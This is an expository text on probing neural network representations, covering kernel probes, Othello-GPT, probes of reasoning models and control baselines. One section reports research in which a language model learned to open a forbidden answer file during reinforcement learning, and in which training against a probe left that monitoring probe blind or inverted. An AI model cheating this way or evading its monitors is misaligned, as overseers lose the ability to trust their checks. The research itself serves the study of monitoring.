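White and colleagues saw no reason why BERT should store syntax in a form that suits a linear map. They wanted a non-linear structural probe with exactly as many parameters as the linear one, because replacing the matrix *B* with an MLP would have meant comparing probes of very different sizes.

They started from the observation that the structural probe is a case of metric learning, in which a model learns a distance function from examples of how far apart things should be. Researchers in that field often make a distance non-linear with a kernel. A kernel κ(*x*, *y*) is a function of two vectors that equals the dot product of φ(*x*) and φ(*y*), where φ maps the vectors into another space, usually with more dimensions. Multiplying out the squared distance in the new space gives

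‖φ(*x*) − φ(*y*)‖² = κ(*x*, *x*) − 2κ(*x*, *y*) + κ(*y*, *y*)

The right-hand side contains only κ, so the researcher can calculate distances in the new space without computing φ (the kernel trick for distances).

In White and colleagues' probe, *x* and *y* are the transformed word vectors *Bh*ᵢ and *Bh*ⱼ. If κ is the ordinary dot product, φ leaves these vectors unchanged and the result is the linear structural probe. White and colleagues also tried three non-linear kernels.

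The polynomial kernel adds a constant to the dot product and raises the result to a power. With two coordinates, a constant of zero and a power of 2, it equals

(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂)² = *x*₁²*y*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*y*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂²*y*₂²

This is the dot product of (*x*₁², √2*x*₁*x*₂, *x*₂²) with the corresponding vector for *y*. The new space therefore has a coordinate for the product *x*₁*x*₂, which the XOR problem requires.

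The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

κ(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) = exp(−‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. It is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Since κ(*x*, *x*) and κ(*y*, *y*) are both 1, the squared distance is

*d*² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, squared lengths of 1, 4 and 9 become about 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. Nearby words keep clearly different distances, while distant pairs all end up just below 2. The sigmoid kernel applies an S-shaped function to the dot product.

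White and colleagues tested the probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT. The table shows UUAS and the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances:

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, polynomial | UUAS, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
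| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovered significantly more links in all six languages, but its distance correlation fell in English, Finnish and Korean. The polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel lowered UUAS in every language, for example to 41.62 in English.

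### Why the RBF probe recovers more links

White and colleagues infer from the higher UUAS that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, but this doesn't follow. In the RBF formula, *d*² rises whenever ‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖² rises, so the kernel never changes which of two pairs is closer. The minimum spanning tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order. A linear structural probe that used the matrix *B* from a trained RBF probe would therefore produce the same trees and scores.

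The improvement must therefore come from how the kernel affects the training of *B*. The RBF probe's squared distance is always below 2. It can reach the target of 1 for two linked words, but the target for any other pair is at least 2, so training keeps pushing those words apart whether they are 2 or 12 links from each other. This in effect trains the probe to tell linked pairs from all others, which is close to what UUAS measures. The linear probe also has to get the distances between remote words right, and a matrix that does this well may be worse at picking out direct links.

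White and colleagues use part of this argument to explain the drops in distance correlation. They point out that the exponential makes the gradient vanish for distant words, so the probe mainly fits nearby ones.

The polynomial kernel is a better test of non-linear encoding because it can change the order of distances. For example, if the transformed vectors are single numbers, squaring the dot product makes the distance between 1 and −1 zero. With this kernel, both UUAS and distance correlation rose in English and Tamil but fell in the other four languages.

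The two kernels also show that probes with the same number of parameters can differ in capacity. All of White and colleagues' probes learn a matrix *B* of the same size. With the same matrix, the polynomial probe can produce trees that the linear probe can't, but the RBF probe can only produce trees that the linear probe can also produce. An extreme case is a classifier that predicts the sign of sin(*ax*), which has only one parameter, yet for any labelling of suitably placed points, some value of *a* produces it. White and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of equal complexity depends on the number of parameters being a good measure of complexity.

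Regularisation may also explain some of the gain. White and colleagues considered penalising either the sum of the squared entries of the matrix *A* = *B*ᵀ*B* or its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), which favours matrices that use few dimensions. They credit the improvement to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization", but they report only one score per kernel, so it is unclear how much a penalty alone would have helped the linear probe. A penalty may be especially useful with the RBF kernel, because a large *B* moves most pairs into the range where the gradient is almost zero.

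White and colleagues write the loss with plain distances, although Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distances worked better. If the linear baseline also used plain distances, it was weaker than it could have been.

### The resemblance to attention

White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. Attention gives a pair of words a weight proportional to

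exp((*Kh*ᵢ) · (*Qh*ⱼ) / √*m*)

where *K* and *Q* are learned matrices and *m* is the number of dimensions they map to. If *Bh*ᵢ and *Bh*ⱼ both have length 1, then ‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖² = 2 − 2(*Bh*ᵢ) · (*Bh*ⱼ). With σ² = √*m*, the RBF kernel becomes a constant times exp((*Bh*ᵢ) · (*Bh*ⱼ) / √*m*), which has the same form as the attention weight.

The match is looser than the formulas suggest because *K* and *Q* are different matrices. "Dogs" can therefore attend strongly to "chase" while "chase" attends weakly to "dogs", whereas a distance is the same in both directions. BERT's final layer also has no attention layer after it, but White and colleagues argue that skip connections carry most of a representation unchanged from layer to layer, so the final vectors should be organised much like the earlier ones.

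The assumption of unit length causes a more serious problem. Two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of at most 4. Each attention head in BERT has 64 dimensions, so σ² would be 8, and the kernel would turn squared distances of 1 and 4 into about 0.12 and 0.44, which is almost the original ratio. Under the conditions that make the RBF kernel resemble attention, it is therefore nearly linear and barely compresses large distances. The resulting distances are also too small for linked words to reach the target of 1, so a well-trained probe probably operates under quite different conditions.

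Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probes because they found the description of the distance unclear. They designed their own versions, which apply a non-linear function to each word's transformed vector before taking the distance. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF version scored 69.71 UUAS and the linear probe scored 66.65. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.77 and 60.10.

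As printed, Pal and Pawar's RBF formula turns each word into a single number, so the minimum spanning tree is a chain in which no word has more than two links. A UUAS of almost 70 would be surprising for chains, so their code probably differs from the formula. Either way, the result doesn't replicate White and colleagues' probe.

In 2025 tests, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the linear probe struggled with deeply nested links. When the upper word of a link was ten levels down in the tree, the trained probe was about as accurate as distances between the untransformed vectors. They tested only linear maps, so a polynomial or MLP probe would be worth trying on these links.

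### Concept activation regions

In image networks too, a flat boundary can fail to separate a concept from its counterexamples. Suppose a layer represents striped animals at −2 along some coordinate, striped shirts at 2, and pictures without stripes at 0. No single threshold separates the striped pictures from the rest, so a CAV cannot describe stripes in this layer.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) represents a concept as a region of the representation space instead of a vector. A classifier with an RBF kernel adds up a new picture's similarity to the labelled concept pictures and subtracts its similarity to the labelled counterexamples. The concept's region is where this total is positive, and it can consist of separate pieces. For example, with σ = 1, one concept picture at each of −2 and 2, and one counterexample at 0, the total is about 0.86 at −2 and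 2, and about −0.73 at 0.

The kernel depends only on distances, so rotating the whole representation space doesn't change how the classifier labels any picture. This is useful because rotations can leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Stretching some coordinates more than others would still change the result.

Because a region has no single direction, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's pictures whose representations fall inside the region. If this share is 0.9 for zebras and stripes, the network represents 90 per cent of the zebra pictures the way it represents striped ones. Unlike TCAV, this measure doesn't use the gradient of the class score, so it doesn't show whether stripes make the network more likely to answer "zebra".

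Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions fit the distribution of concepts better than CAVs do and give explanations that agree more closely with human annotations. If annotators mark which pictures show a concept, this agreement is evidence that the region matches the concept.

### The Othello probes

The best-known case of a non-linear probe that later turned out to be unnecessary involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves until it produced legal ones. The model never received a picture or description of the board.

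Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they used 64 MLPs, one per square. Their error rate was 26.2 per cent on a network with random weights and 1.7 per cent on the trained one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the linear probes' error rate was more than 20 per cent in every layer, only slightly better than an MLP on the random network. The model seemed to have learned the board state but stored it non-linearly.

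In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Black discs are "mine" at odd-numbered steps and "yours" at even-numbered ones. With these labels, linear probes reached high accuracy by the fourth layer on 1,000 held-out games.

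The colour labels created an XOR problem. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is the product *m* × *t*, with +1 for black, which is XOR written with +1s and −1s. Across all steps, "mine" discs are black about as often as they are white, so a linear probe trained on all steps can learn almost nothing about colour from the direction for "mine". It can still detect empty squares, because the change of turn doesn't affect them. An MLP can recover the colour by combining *m* and *t*, and so could two linear probes, one for odd steps and one for even steps.

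The relabelling also suits the task. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and the rule is the same for both colours. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one set of weights for both players.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with the new labels worked even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict which squares a move flips.

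Li and colleagues were right that the network had information about the board, and their probes correctly showed that colour was not linearly readable from the representation. But a label that only an MLP can predict may be a combination of other labels that a linear probe can predict easily, and a researcher cannot tell this from the MLP's score.

Relabelling doesn't always help. In one run of Saurez and colleagues' division experiment, a linear probe did poorly on the labels the network had learned to predict.

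### Linear and MLP probes on models that reason at length

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's representation of a question to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would answer correctly. With such predictions, a user could send only difficult questions to an expensive model.

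They compared linear probes with MLPs that had one hidden layer of 256 units. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. On mathematics problems, the probes predicted whether the most common of five answers was correct. In a separate test on problems from school competitions, they predicted the share of correct answers:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Correlation with share correct, linear | Correlation with share correct, MLP |
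|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The linear probe got worse as reasoning effort increased. At high effort, the MLP recovered most of the lost AUROC, which led Lugoloobi and colleagues to suggest that the information was still present but no longer linearly separable. The MLP had no such advantage at medium effort. It was much worse than the linear probe at predicting the share of correct answers. On programming problems, it had a lower AUROC than the linear probe for all six combinations of model and reasoning effort.

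The gap of 0.12 at high effort is weaker evidence than it looks. The AUROC is an average over three sets of problems. One set, from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the AUROC for this set depends on how the probe ranks two failures. If the probes did equally well on the other two sets, a difference of 0.36 on this one would produce the whole gap. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP was 0.07 better than the linear probe when the model gave one answer and 0.08 worse when the researchers took the most common of five, so differences in both directions seem normal in this study.

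The MLP scored 0.11 on the same problems where the linear probe scored 0.40, even though an MLP can closely imitate a linear probe. The representation evidently contains information that the MLP failed to learn. Lack of data is a likely reason, since the training set for predicting the share of correct answers had only 640 problems, while the MLP had 256 weights for every coordinate of the representation.

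Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how linear separability changes while a model reasons. They gave Mistral's language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested true-or-false expressions to solve one operation at a time. For each operation, they grouped the representations by whether its result was true or false. They then estimated how many dimensions a random projection must keep for a flat boundary to still separate the two groups. Needing fewer dimensions means higher separability. This measure has no trained weights, so it doesn't depend on how well a probe fits.

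Separability rose sharply just before the model wrote down an operation's result, fell back almost to its baseline, and rose again when a later operation required the result. But a trained linear probe could still predict the result with more than 90 per cent accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. A drop in separability therefore does not show that a linear probe will fail or that a researcher needs an MLP. Chun and colleagues trained only linear probes and acknowledge that the model may also use non-linear structure that their measure does not capture.

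## How a probe differs from an ordinary supervised network

A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, and researchers train it like any other classifier. They collect labelled examples, choose a loss, lower it by gradient descent and measure accuracy on held-out examples. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) calls probes and supervised models mathematically equivalent but says that they have different goals. These goals determine which weights training may change and how powerful a model the researcher wants.

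### One network with a frozen part

If we attach a probe *g* to the part of the network *h* that it reads, we get *g*(*h*(*x*)), which takes in a sentence or picture and returns a label. This is a supervised network like any other. Write θ for the weights of *h* and φ for those of *g*. The loss on one example depends on both, and the chain rule gives the gradient for θ:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂*g* · ∂*g*/∂*h* · ∂*h*/∂θ

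This gradient is usually not zero, so the right change to the network would lower the probe's loss. Ordinary training uses the gradient to update θ along with φ, but a researcher training a probe updates only φ.

Suppose the representation is *h* = θ*x* and the output is *g* = φ*h*, with *x* = 2, θ = 1 and φ = 0.5. The representation is then 2 and the output is 1. If the correct output is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −4 for φ and −2 for θ. With a step size of 0.1, training the probe raises only φ, to 0.9, and the output becomes 1.8. Ordinary training also raises θ to 1.2, and the output becomes 2.16. But this changes the representation from 2 to 2.4, so the researcher is no longer studying the original network.

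Training a probe on saved representations doesn't require the gradient for θ. But Alain and Bengio also attached probes to networks that were still learning, where they had to block the gradient. A stop-gradient operation does this by passing the representation forward unchanged but treating it as a constant in the gradient computation. They mark such a connection in their diagrams with the symbol for a diode, which lets current through in only one direction.

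The last layer of a classifier computes the same kind of function as a linear probe of the layer before it. Once training has converged, no other linear probe with the same regularisation can have a lower training loss, because the gradient for the last layer's weights is zero and the loss is convex in these weights when the earlier layers are fixed. But the earlier layers adapted to the last layer as they trained together, whereas a separate probe's errors don't change the representations it is trained on.

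### Input, capacity and the meaning of a score

An ordinary part-of-speech tagger has to learn from text how context affects a word's tag, whereas a probe's input is a vector that may already reflect the context. A linear classifier given only the word "walk", without its context, must assign it the same tag in every sentence. If a linear probe can distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb using only the word's vector, the network must have used the context to compute that vector.

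The two kinds of model also call for different amounts of capacity. The Penn Treebank has 45 part-of-speech tags, and the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, represents each token with 768 numbers. The probes would have these sizes:

| Probe | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 768 × 45 + 45 | 34,605 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | (768 × 1,000 + 1,000) + (1,000 × 45 + 45) | 814,045 |

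Both classifiers are tiny compared with GPT-2's 117 million parameters, but the second is more than 23 times as large as the first. Someone who needs a good tagger should choose the larger one if it does better on the test set, but someone studying GPT-2 has a reason to prefer the smaller one, because the larger one can learn more of the task by itself. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* recommends that a probe score high on vectors that reflect context and low on vectors that don't. Requiring low scores on some inputs would make little sense for a commercial tagger.

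A tagger's score measures how well the tagger itself performs. If it is right 97 per cent of the time, its users needn't care which layers are responsible. Researchers instead treat a probe's score as a measurement of the network being probed. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) sets out the usual interpretation, in which high accuracy on held-out data means that the property is decodable from the representation and that the network has learned it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as Alain and Bengio's results on an untrained network show.

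Kulmizev and Nivre contrast probing with tests of behaviour. For example, a researcher can check whether a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". This requires no additional training, so there is no second model that could have learned the answer. But the test shows only whether the model gets the agreement right, not which layer contains the information that the subject is plural.

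### Auxiliary classifiers, fine-tuning and other borderline cases

Inception v3 has an auxiliary classifier, a side branch that predicts the object category from an intermediate layer. It resembles a probe, but its gradient flows back into the layers below it and helps train them. Developers can discard the branch after training. Alain and Bengio found that its error was slightly lower than the main output's during the part of training they examined.

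The branch's accuracy doesn't measure how well the intermediate layer would have separated the categories without the branch, because the lower layers adapted to it. If a researcher froze the finished network and trained a new classifier at the same point, that classifier would be a probe. Its score would correctly reflect the network as it is now, including any effects of the branch.

Linear evaluation fits the definition of a probe completely. Some image models, such as Meta's DINOv2, learn from unlabeled pictures. To compare these models, developers freeze each one, train a linear classifier on its representations and rank the models by the classifier's accuracy. The computation is the same as in Alain and Bengio's experiment on ResNet-50, but the developers want to know which model provides the most useful features, and may not care what the features represent.

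Ranking models by probe accuracy reduces the effect of what the classifier learns by itself, since every model gets the same kind of classifier. Using the same kind helps less if the models' vectors differ in length. With 1,000 categories, a linear classifier has 385,000 parameters for vectors of 384 numbers and 1,025,000 for vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the second model's classifier has more capacity to fit the labels.

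In fine-tuning, the developer also adds a new output layer to a trained network but trains the older layers too. Because this training may add or remove information, the resulting score shows what the network can learn from the new labels rather than what it represented beforehand.

In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on DINOv2 to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, both with DINOv2 frozen and with it allowed to change. To track the direction that represented the background, they estimated it once when DINOv2 was frozen and usually recomputed it every 100 training steps when DINOv2 could change.

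Partial fine-tuning falls between the two. Suppose a developer adds an output layer to a 12-layer language model that represents each token with 768 numbers, then trains only that layer and the top two original ones. Formally, this is a probe of layer 10, with the first ten layers as *h* and everything above them as *g*. But each of the top two layers typically has about 7 million parameters and starts from weights that already work well with layer 10. Researchers could learn very little from a high score about how layer 10 represents the label. The definition of a probe includes this case, so they also need some limit on the capacity of *g*.

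Concept bottleneck networks, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, build the concepts in during training. A bird classifier of this kind first predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. In one version, the developer trains both steps together on the loss

L = L(species) + λ L(attributes)

Some networks predict a species from a bottleneck of attribute scores. The gradient from the attribute labels shapes such a network, so its attribute predictors aren't probes. The developer trained the bottleneck to represent wing colour, so finding wing colour there isn't a discovery. She knows that the species prediction depends on the attribute scores, which a probe cannot establish, but she doesn't know that each score contains only information about the attribute it is named after. For example, the network could encode other information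 about the species in the difference between a wing-colour score of 0.7 and one of 0.8. If she instead freezes a network, trains a linear classifier on its representations for each attribute, and predicts the species from the classifiers' outputs, the attribute classifiers are probes.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) wanted to do without a separate probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words, and had it predict a special symbol for the word's part of speech. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix of 200 virtual tokens, placed before the sentence, to make the model do this task.

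The prefix reached 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.0 per cent for an MLP probe and 89.6 per cent for a linear one. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix reached only 13.1 per cent, while the MLP probe reached 47.9 per cent and the linear probe 38.8 per cent. Always guessing the most common tag would give 12.6 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix learns much less of the task by itself than the probes do.

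But only the weights stay fixed in this method. GPT-2's layers combine information from the prefix with the words that follow, so the representations differ from those it would compute for the sentence alone. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the prefix's success on the trained model. The result shows that GPT-2 needs little steering to name parts of speech, but it is closer to a fine-tuning result than to a probing result.

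### Probe or parser?

A dependency parser predicts the dependency tree of a sentence. If its inputs are frozen vectors from BERT, it fits the definition of a probe, even if its developer only wants good trees. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) found little agreement on how to distinguish probes from other models, and wrote that the main distinction appeared to be the researcher's intent. They accept that probes should be simpler than models built for performance, but see no other reason to design a probe differently from a model for the same task.

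Their example was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. They compared it with a simple parser, the perceptron probe mentioned earlier, which learns the same kind of matrix *B* but has a different loss:

L = (total length of the true tree's links) − (total length of the minimum spanning tree)

The parser's loss is the length of the true tree minus the length of the minimum spanning tree, both measured with the predicted distances *d*. It is zero if the true tree is also the shortest. Suppose the model predicts distances of 5 between "dogs" and "chase", 6 between "chase" and "cats", and 7 between "dogs" and "cats". The minimum spanning tree consists of the two true links, so the parser's loss is 5 + 6 − 11 = 0. The structural probe would still have a large loss, because the true distances are 1, 1 and 2.

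Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both models on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered more links in seven of them, and its UUAS in English was 11.1 points higher. The structural probe's predicted distances correlated more strongly with the true distances in all nine. Unsurprisingly, each model did better on the measure closest to its loss. When they instead calculated distances by counting links in the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in favour of the parser.

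"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" tentatively recommends UUAS, partly because researchers understand it better, and concludes that the parser is the better tool for syntactic probing. Measured by UUAS, the structural probe had underestimated how much syntax a linear map could recover from BERT.

One of the paper's reviewers defended the structural probe's design, arguing that the parser's loss already assumes the answer is a tree, so a researcher who uses it can't ask whether the probe discovered trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, expressed as distances.

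Their reply is fair, but the two losses test different hypotheses. Hewitt and Manning asked whether squared distances between transformed vectors match tree distances. The parser's loss can be zero when the distances are 5, 6 and 7, so a perfect UUAS would not answer that question. If the question is how many links a linear map can recover, the parser is the better choice, because the structural probe's loss adds an unnecessary constraint. The researcher's intent therefore does matter for the design, because it determines which loss tests the hypothesis, but a probe can still use the same loss as a parser.

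### When a probe's output trains the network

Alain and Bengio suggested training a network so that some of its layers become less useful to linear classifiers. They pointed out that this would make the probes invasive, since the probes would send a signal back to the network.

Goodfire has been developing methods of this general kind for language models. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, from earlier in 2026, used probe readings as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The aim was to reduce hallucinations, and the company reported that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. In November, Fel and colleagues examined more closely what such training does to the probe. Their general objective is

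L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

R is the loss for the task, ω measures how far the network violates a rule about an unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, but the model was instructed not to open it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. Fel and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. This almost eliminated the cheating, and the model learned to solve 96 to 98 per cent of the problems honestly.

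They tried this with and without letting the gradient pass through the probe's score. If they block the gradient, the score only affects which attempts training makes more likely. If they let it through, training can also lower an attempt's score without changing what the model wrote. For a linear probe with score *v* · *z* + *b*, the gradient with respect to the representation *z* is *v*. A step of size η against it changes *z* to *z* − η*v*, which lowers the score by η‖*v*‖² whether or not the model has cheated.

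Both versions stopped the cheating, but they affected the probe differently. Fel and colleagues ran saved attempts by the original model through the trained one and applied the original probe. After 150 updates, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions) had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 if the gradient had passed through the score, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 if it had not. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was still linearly readable, but along a different direction.

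The probe can even end up performing worse than chance. In a second experiment, on harmful answers from Mistral-7B, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.30 after 400 updates with the gradient passing through it, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. A refitted probe again recovered most of the signal. Someone relying on the old probe's low scores would have wrongly concluded that the harmful content was gone from the representations. These results come from a single training run, but they agree with the first experiment.

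When a separate frozen model scores the text, training cannot change the representations the probe receives, but it can still change the text. After long enough training, Mistral's answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen model scored as harmless.

Fel and colleagues explain why information returns after training has removed it from one direction. In their simplest model, a linear encoder *W* feeds an output layer with weights *w*, and a fixed matrix *P* between them removes the direction that encodes an unwanted feature *x*ᵤ. Gradient descent then changes the column of *W* that reads this feature in proportion to

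−*Pw* · E(δ*x*ᵤ)

where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and E is the average over examples. If the feature helps with the task, removing it causes errors that correlate with it, so the average isn't zero. The encoder therefore starts to write the feature along *Pw*, a direction that *P* leaves intact and that the output layer already reads.

Repeatedly finding and removing the new direction worked badly in a small non-linear network when Fel and colleagues did it often. When they recomputed the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe could explain at least 90 per cent of the variation in the feature just before the next removal. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe could explain at most 1.4 per cent, but an MLP probe could explain 99 per cent. The network still used the feature but now encoded it roughly as a product with other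 features, which a linear probe misses for the same reason that it fails on XOR.

In a similar experiment on DINOv2, researchers removed the background information that a linear probe could detect at an intermediate layer and kept training the whole network. A linear probe refitted at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, while a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

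Fel and colleagues therefore recommend checking more than the original probe after such training. A researcher can refit a linear probe, try a non-linear one, look at another layer, or have a separate model judge the output. Their largest language model had 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the mostly favourable results hold for frontier models. Refitting also requires labelled examples, which may be hard to collect if the trained model now rarely shows the behaviour. In the experiments on cheating and harmful answers, the researchers could reuse examples from outside the trained model.

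## Telling what the representation contributes from what the probe learns

A probe can learn to predict parts of speech even when each English word is represented by a vector of random numbers. These vectors contain no knowledge of language, but the probe can learn to map the vector for "dog" to "noun". Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested this with an MLP probe in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. The probe tagged 90.2 per cent of words correctly from random word vectors and 90.6 per cent from the word vectors of a trained language model.

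Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state the general objection in one sentence, which breaks down into three premises:

1. The network turns different inputs into different vectors, so a vector loses nothing about its input.
2. Any label that depends only on the input is then a function of the vector.
3. A flexible enough probe can learn any function of the vector, given enough training data.

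If all three hold, a probe can reach high accuracy on any task, even one the network has done nothing to solve, so accuracy alone is not evidence that the representation contributed anything.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) consider the first premise mild in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. All possible sentences can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas coordinates can take a continuum of values, so two sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vector. Random vectors satisfy the premise just as well. The second premise follows from the first. The third fails in practice because real probes have a limited number of parameters and labelled examples. How much a probe can learn by itself within those limits is partly a mathematical question.

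### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Take *p* points in *d* dimensions and give each of them one of two labels, which can happen in 2ᵖ ways. For some of these labellings, a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes perfectly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives their number, in a theorem that now usually bears his name although he credits proofs to several earlier authors:

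C(*p*, *d*) = 2 × [(*p*−1 choose 0) + (*p*−1 choose 1) + … + (*p*−1 choose *d*−1)]

The points must be in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. In three dimensions, for example, no three points may share a plane with the origin.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points leaves at least one possible label for the new point. It leaves both if some boundary that separates the old points passes through the new one, because a tiny tilt then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(*p*, *d*−1) labellings. Therefore

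C(*p*+1, *d*) = C(*p*, *d*) + C(*p*, *d*−1)

and applying this repeatedly, starting from C(1, *d*) = 2, gives the formula. For four points in a plane, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, which is half of the 16 possible labellings.

The share is exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions. Vectors in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe on them can fit every labelling of up to 768 points and half of all labellings of 1,536 points. The share falls sharply around that halfway point, from more than 99.9 per cent at 1,400 points to less than 0.01 per cent at 1,700. Adding a constant to the probe gives it one more dimension, which moves the halfway point to 1,538.

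Perfect accuracy on a training set of this size therefore provides no evidence about the representation. Researchers score probes on held-out data instead. This would solve the problem if every example had its own random label, because the probe could fit the training labels but would do no better than chance on new ones.

A held-out test set protects less well against memorisation when the data is text, because words recur. A probe that has memorised a label for "dog" can use it again whenever "dog" appears in the test set. Memorising then raises held-out accuracy, and the researcher needs another comparison to detect it.

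### Three baselines

The simplest check is to compare a probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label, which matters most when one label dominates. For example, Li and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2 to predict whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Their linear probe was 81.2 per cent accurate, but always guessing the more common label would have scored 78.3 per cent.

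A stronger baseline gives each word the part-of-speech tag it had most often in the training set. Zhang and Bowman found that this gets 89.9 per cent of tags right in the Penn Treebank, which explains why random word vectors did so well. Only the accuracy above this level can come from context.

The third baseline is an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the one under study but random weights. Its vectors do reflect the neighbouring words, because the layers still mix information between positions, but the network has learned nothing about language. Zhang and Bowman used recurrent networks and two tagging tasks. One was part of speech, and the other was supertagging, with 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. They trained their MLP probes on the full set of labelled sentences and on 1 per cent of it, about 400 sentences:

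| Source of the tags | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag of each word | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 93.7% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Probe on a trained language model | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

When trained on all the data, the probe on the language model scored only 3.2 points higher on parts of speech than the probe on the untrained network. With 1 per cent of the data, the probe on the untrained network fell below the word baseline, while the probe on the language model lost only about 2 points. The untrained network's vectors contained enough information for the task, but the probe needed many examples to learn to use it.

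Zhang and Bowman suspected that this probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check whether it could, they trained probes to take one word's vector and predict the word a few positions away. Probes on untrained networks did this better than probes on any trained network. So the trained networks' lead in tagging can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify.

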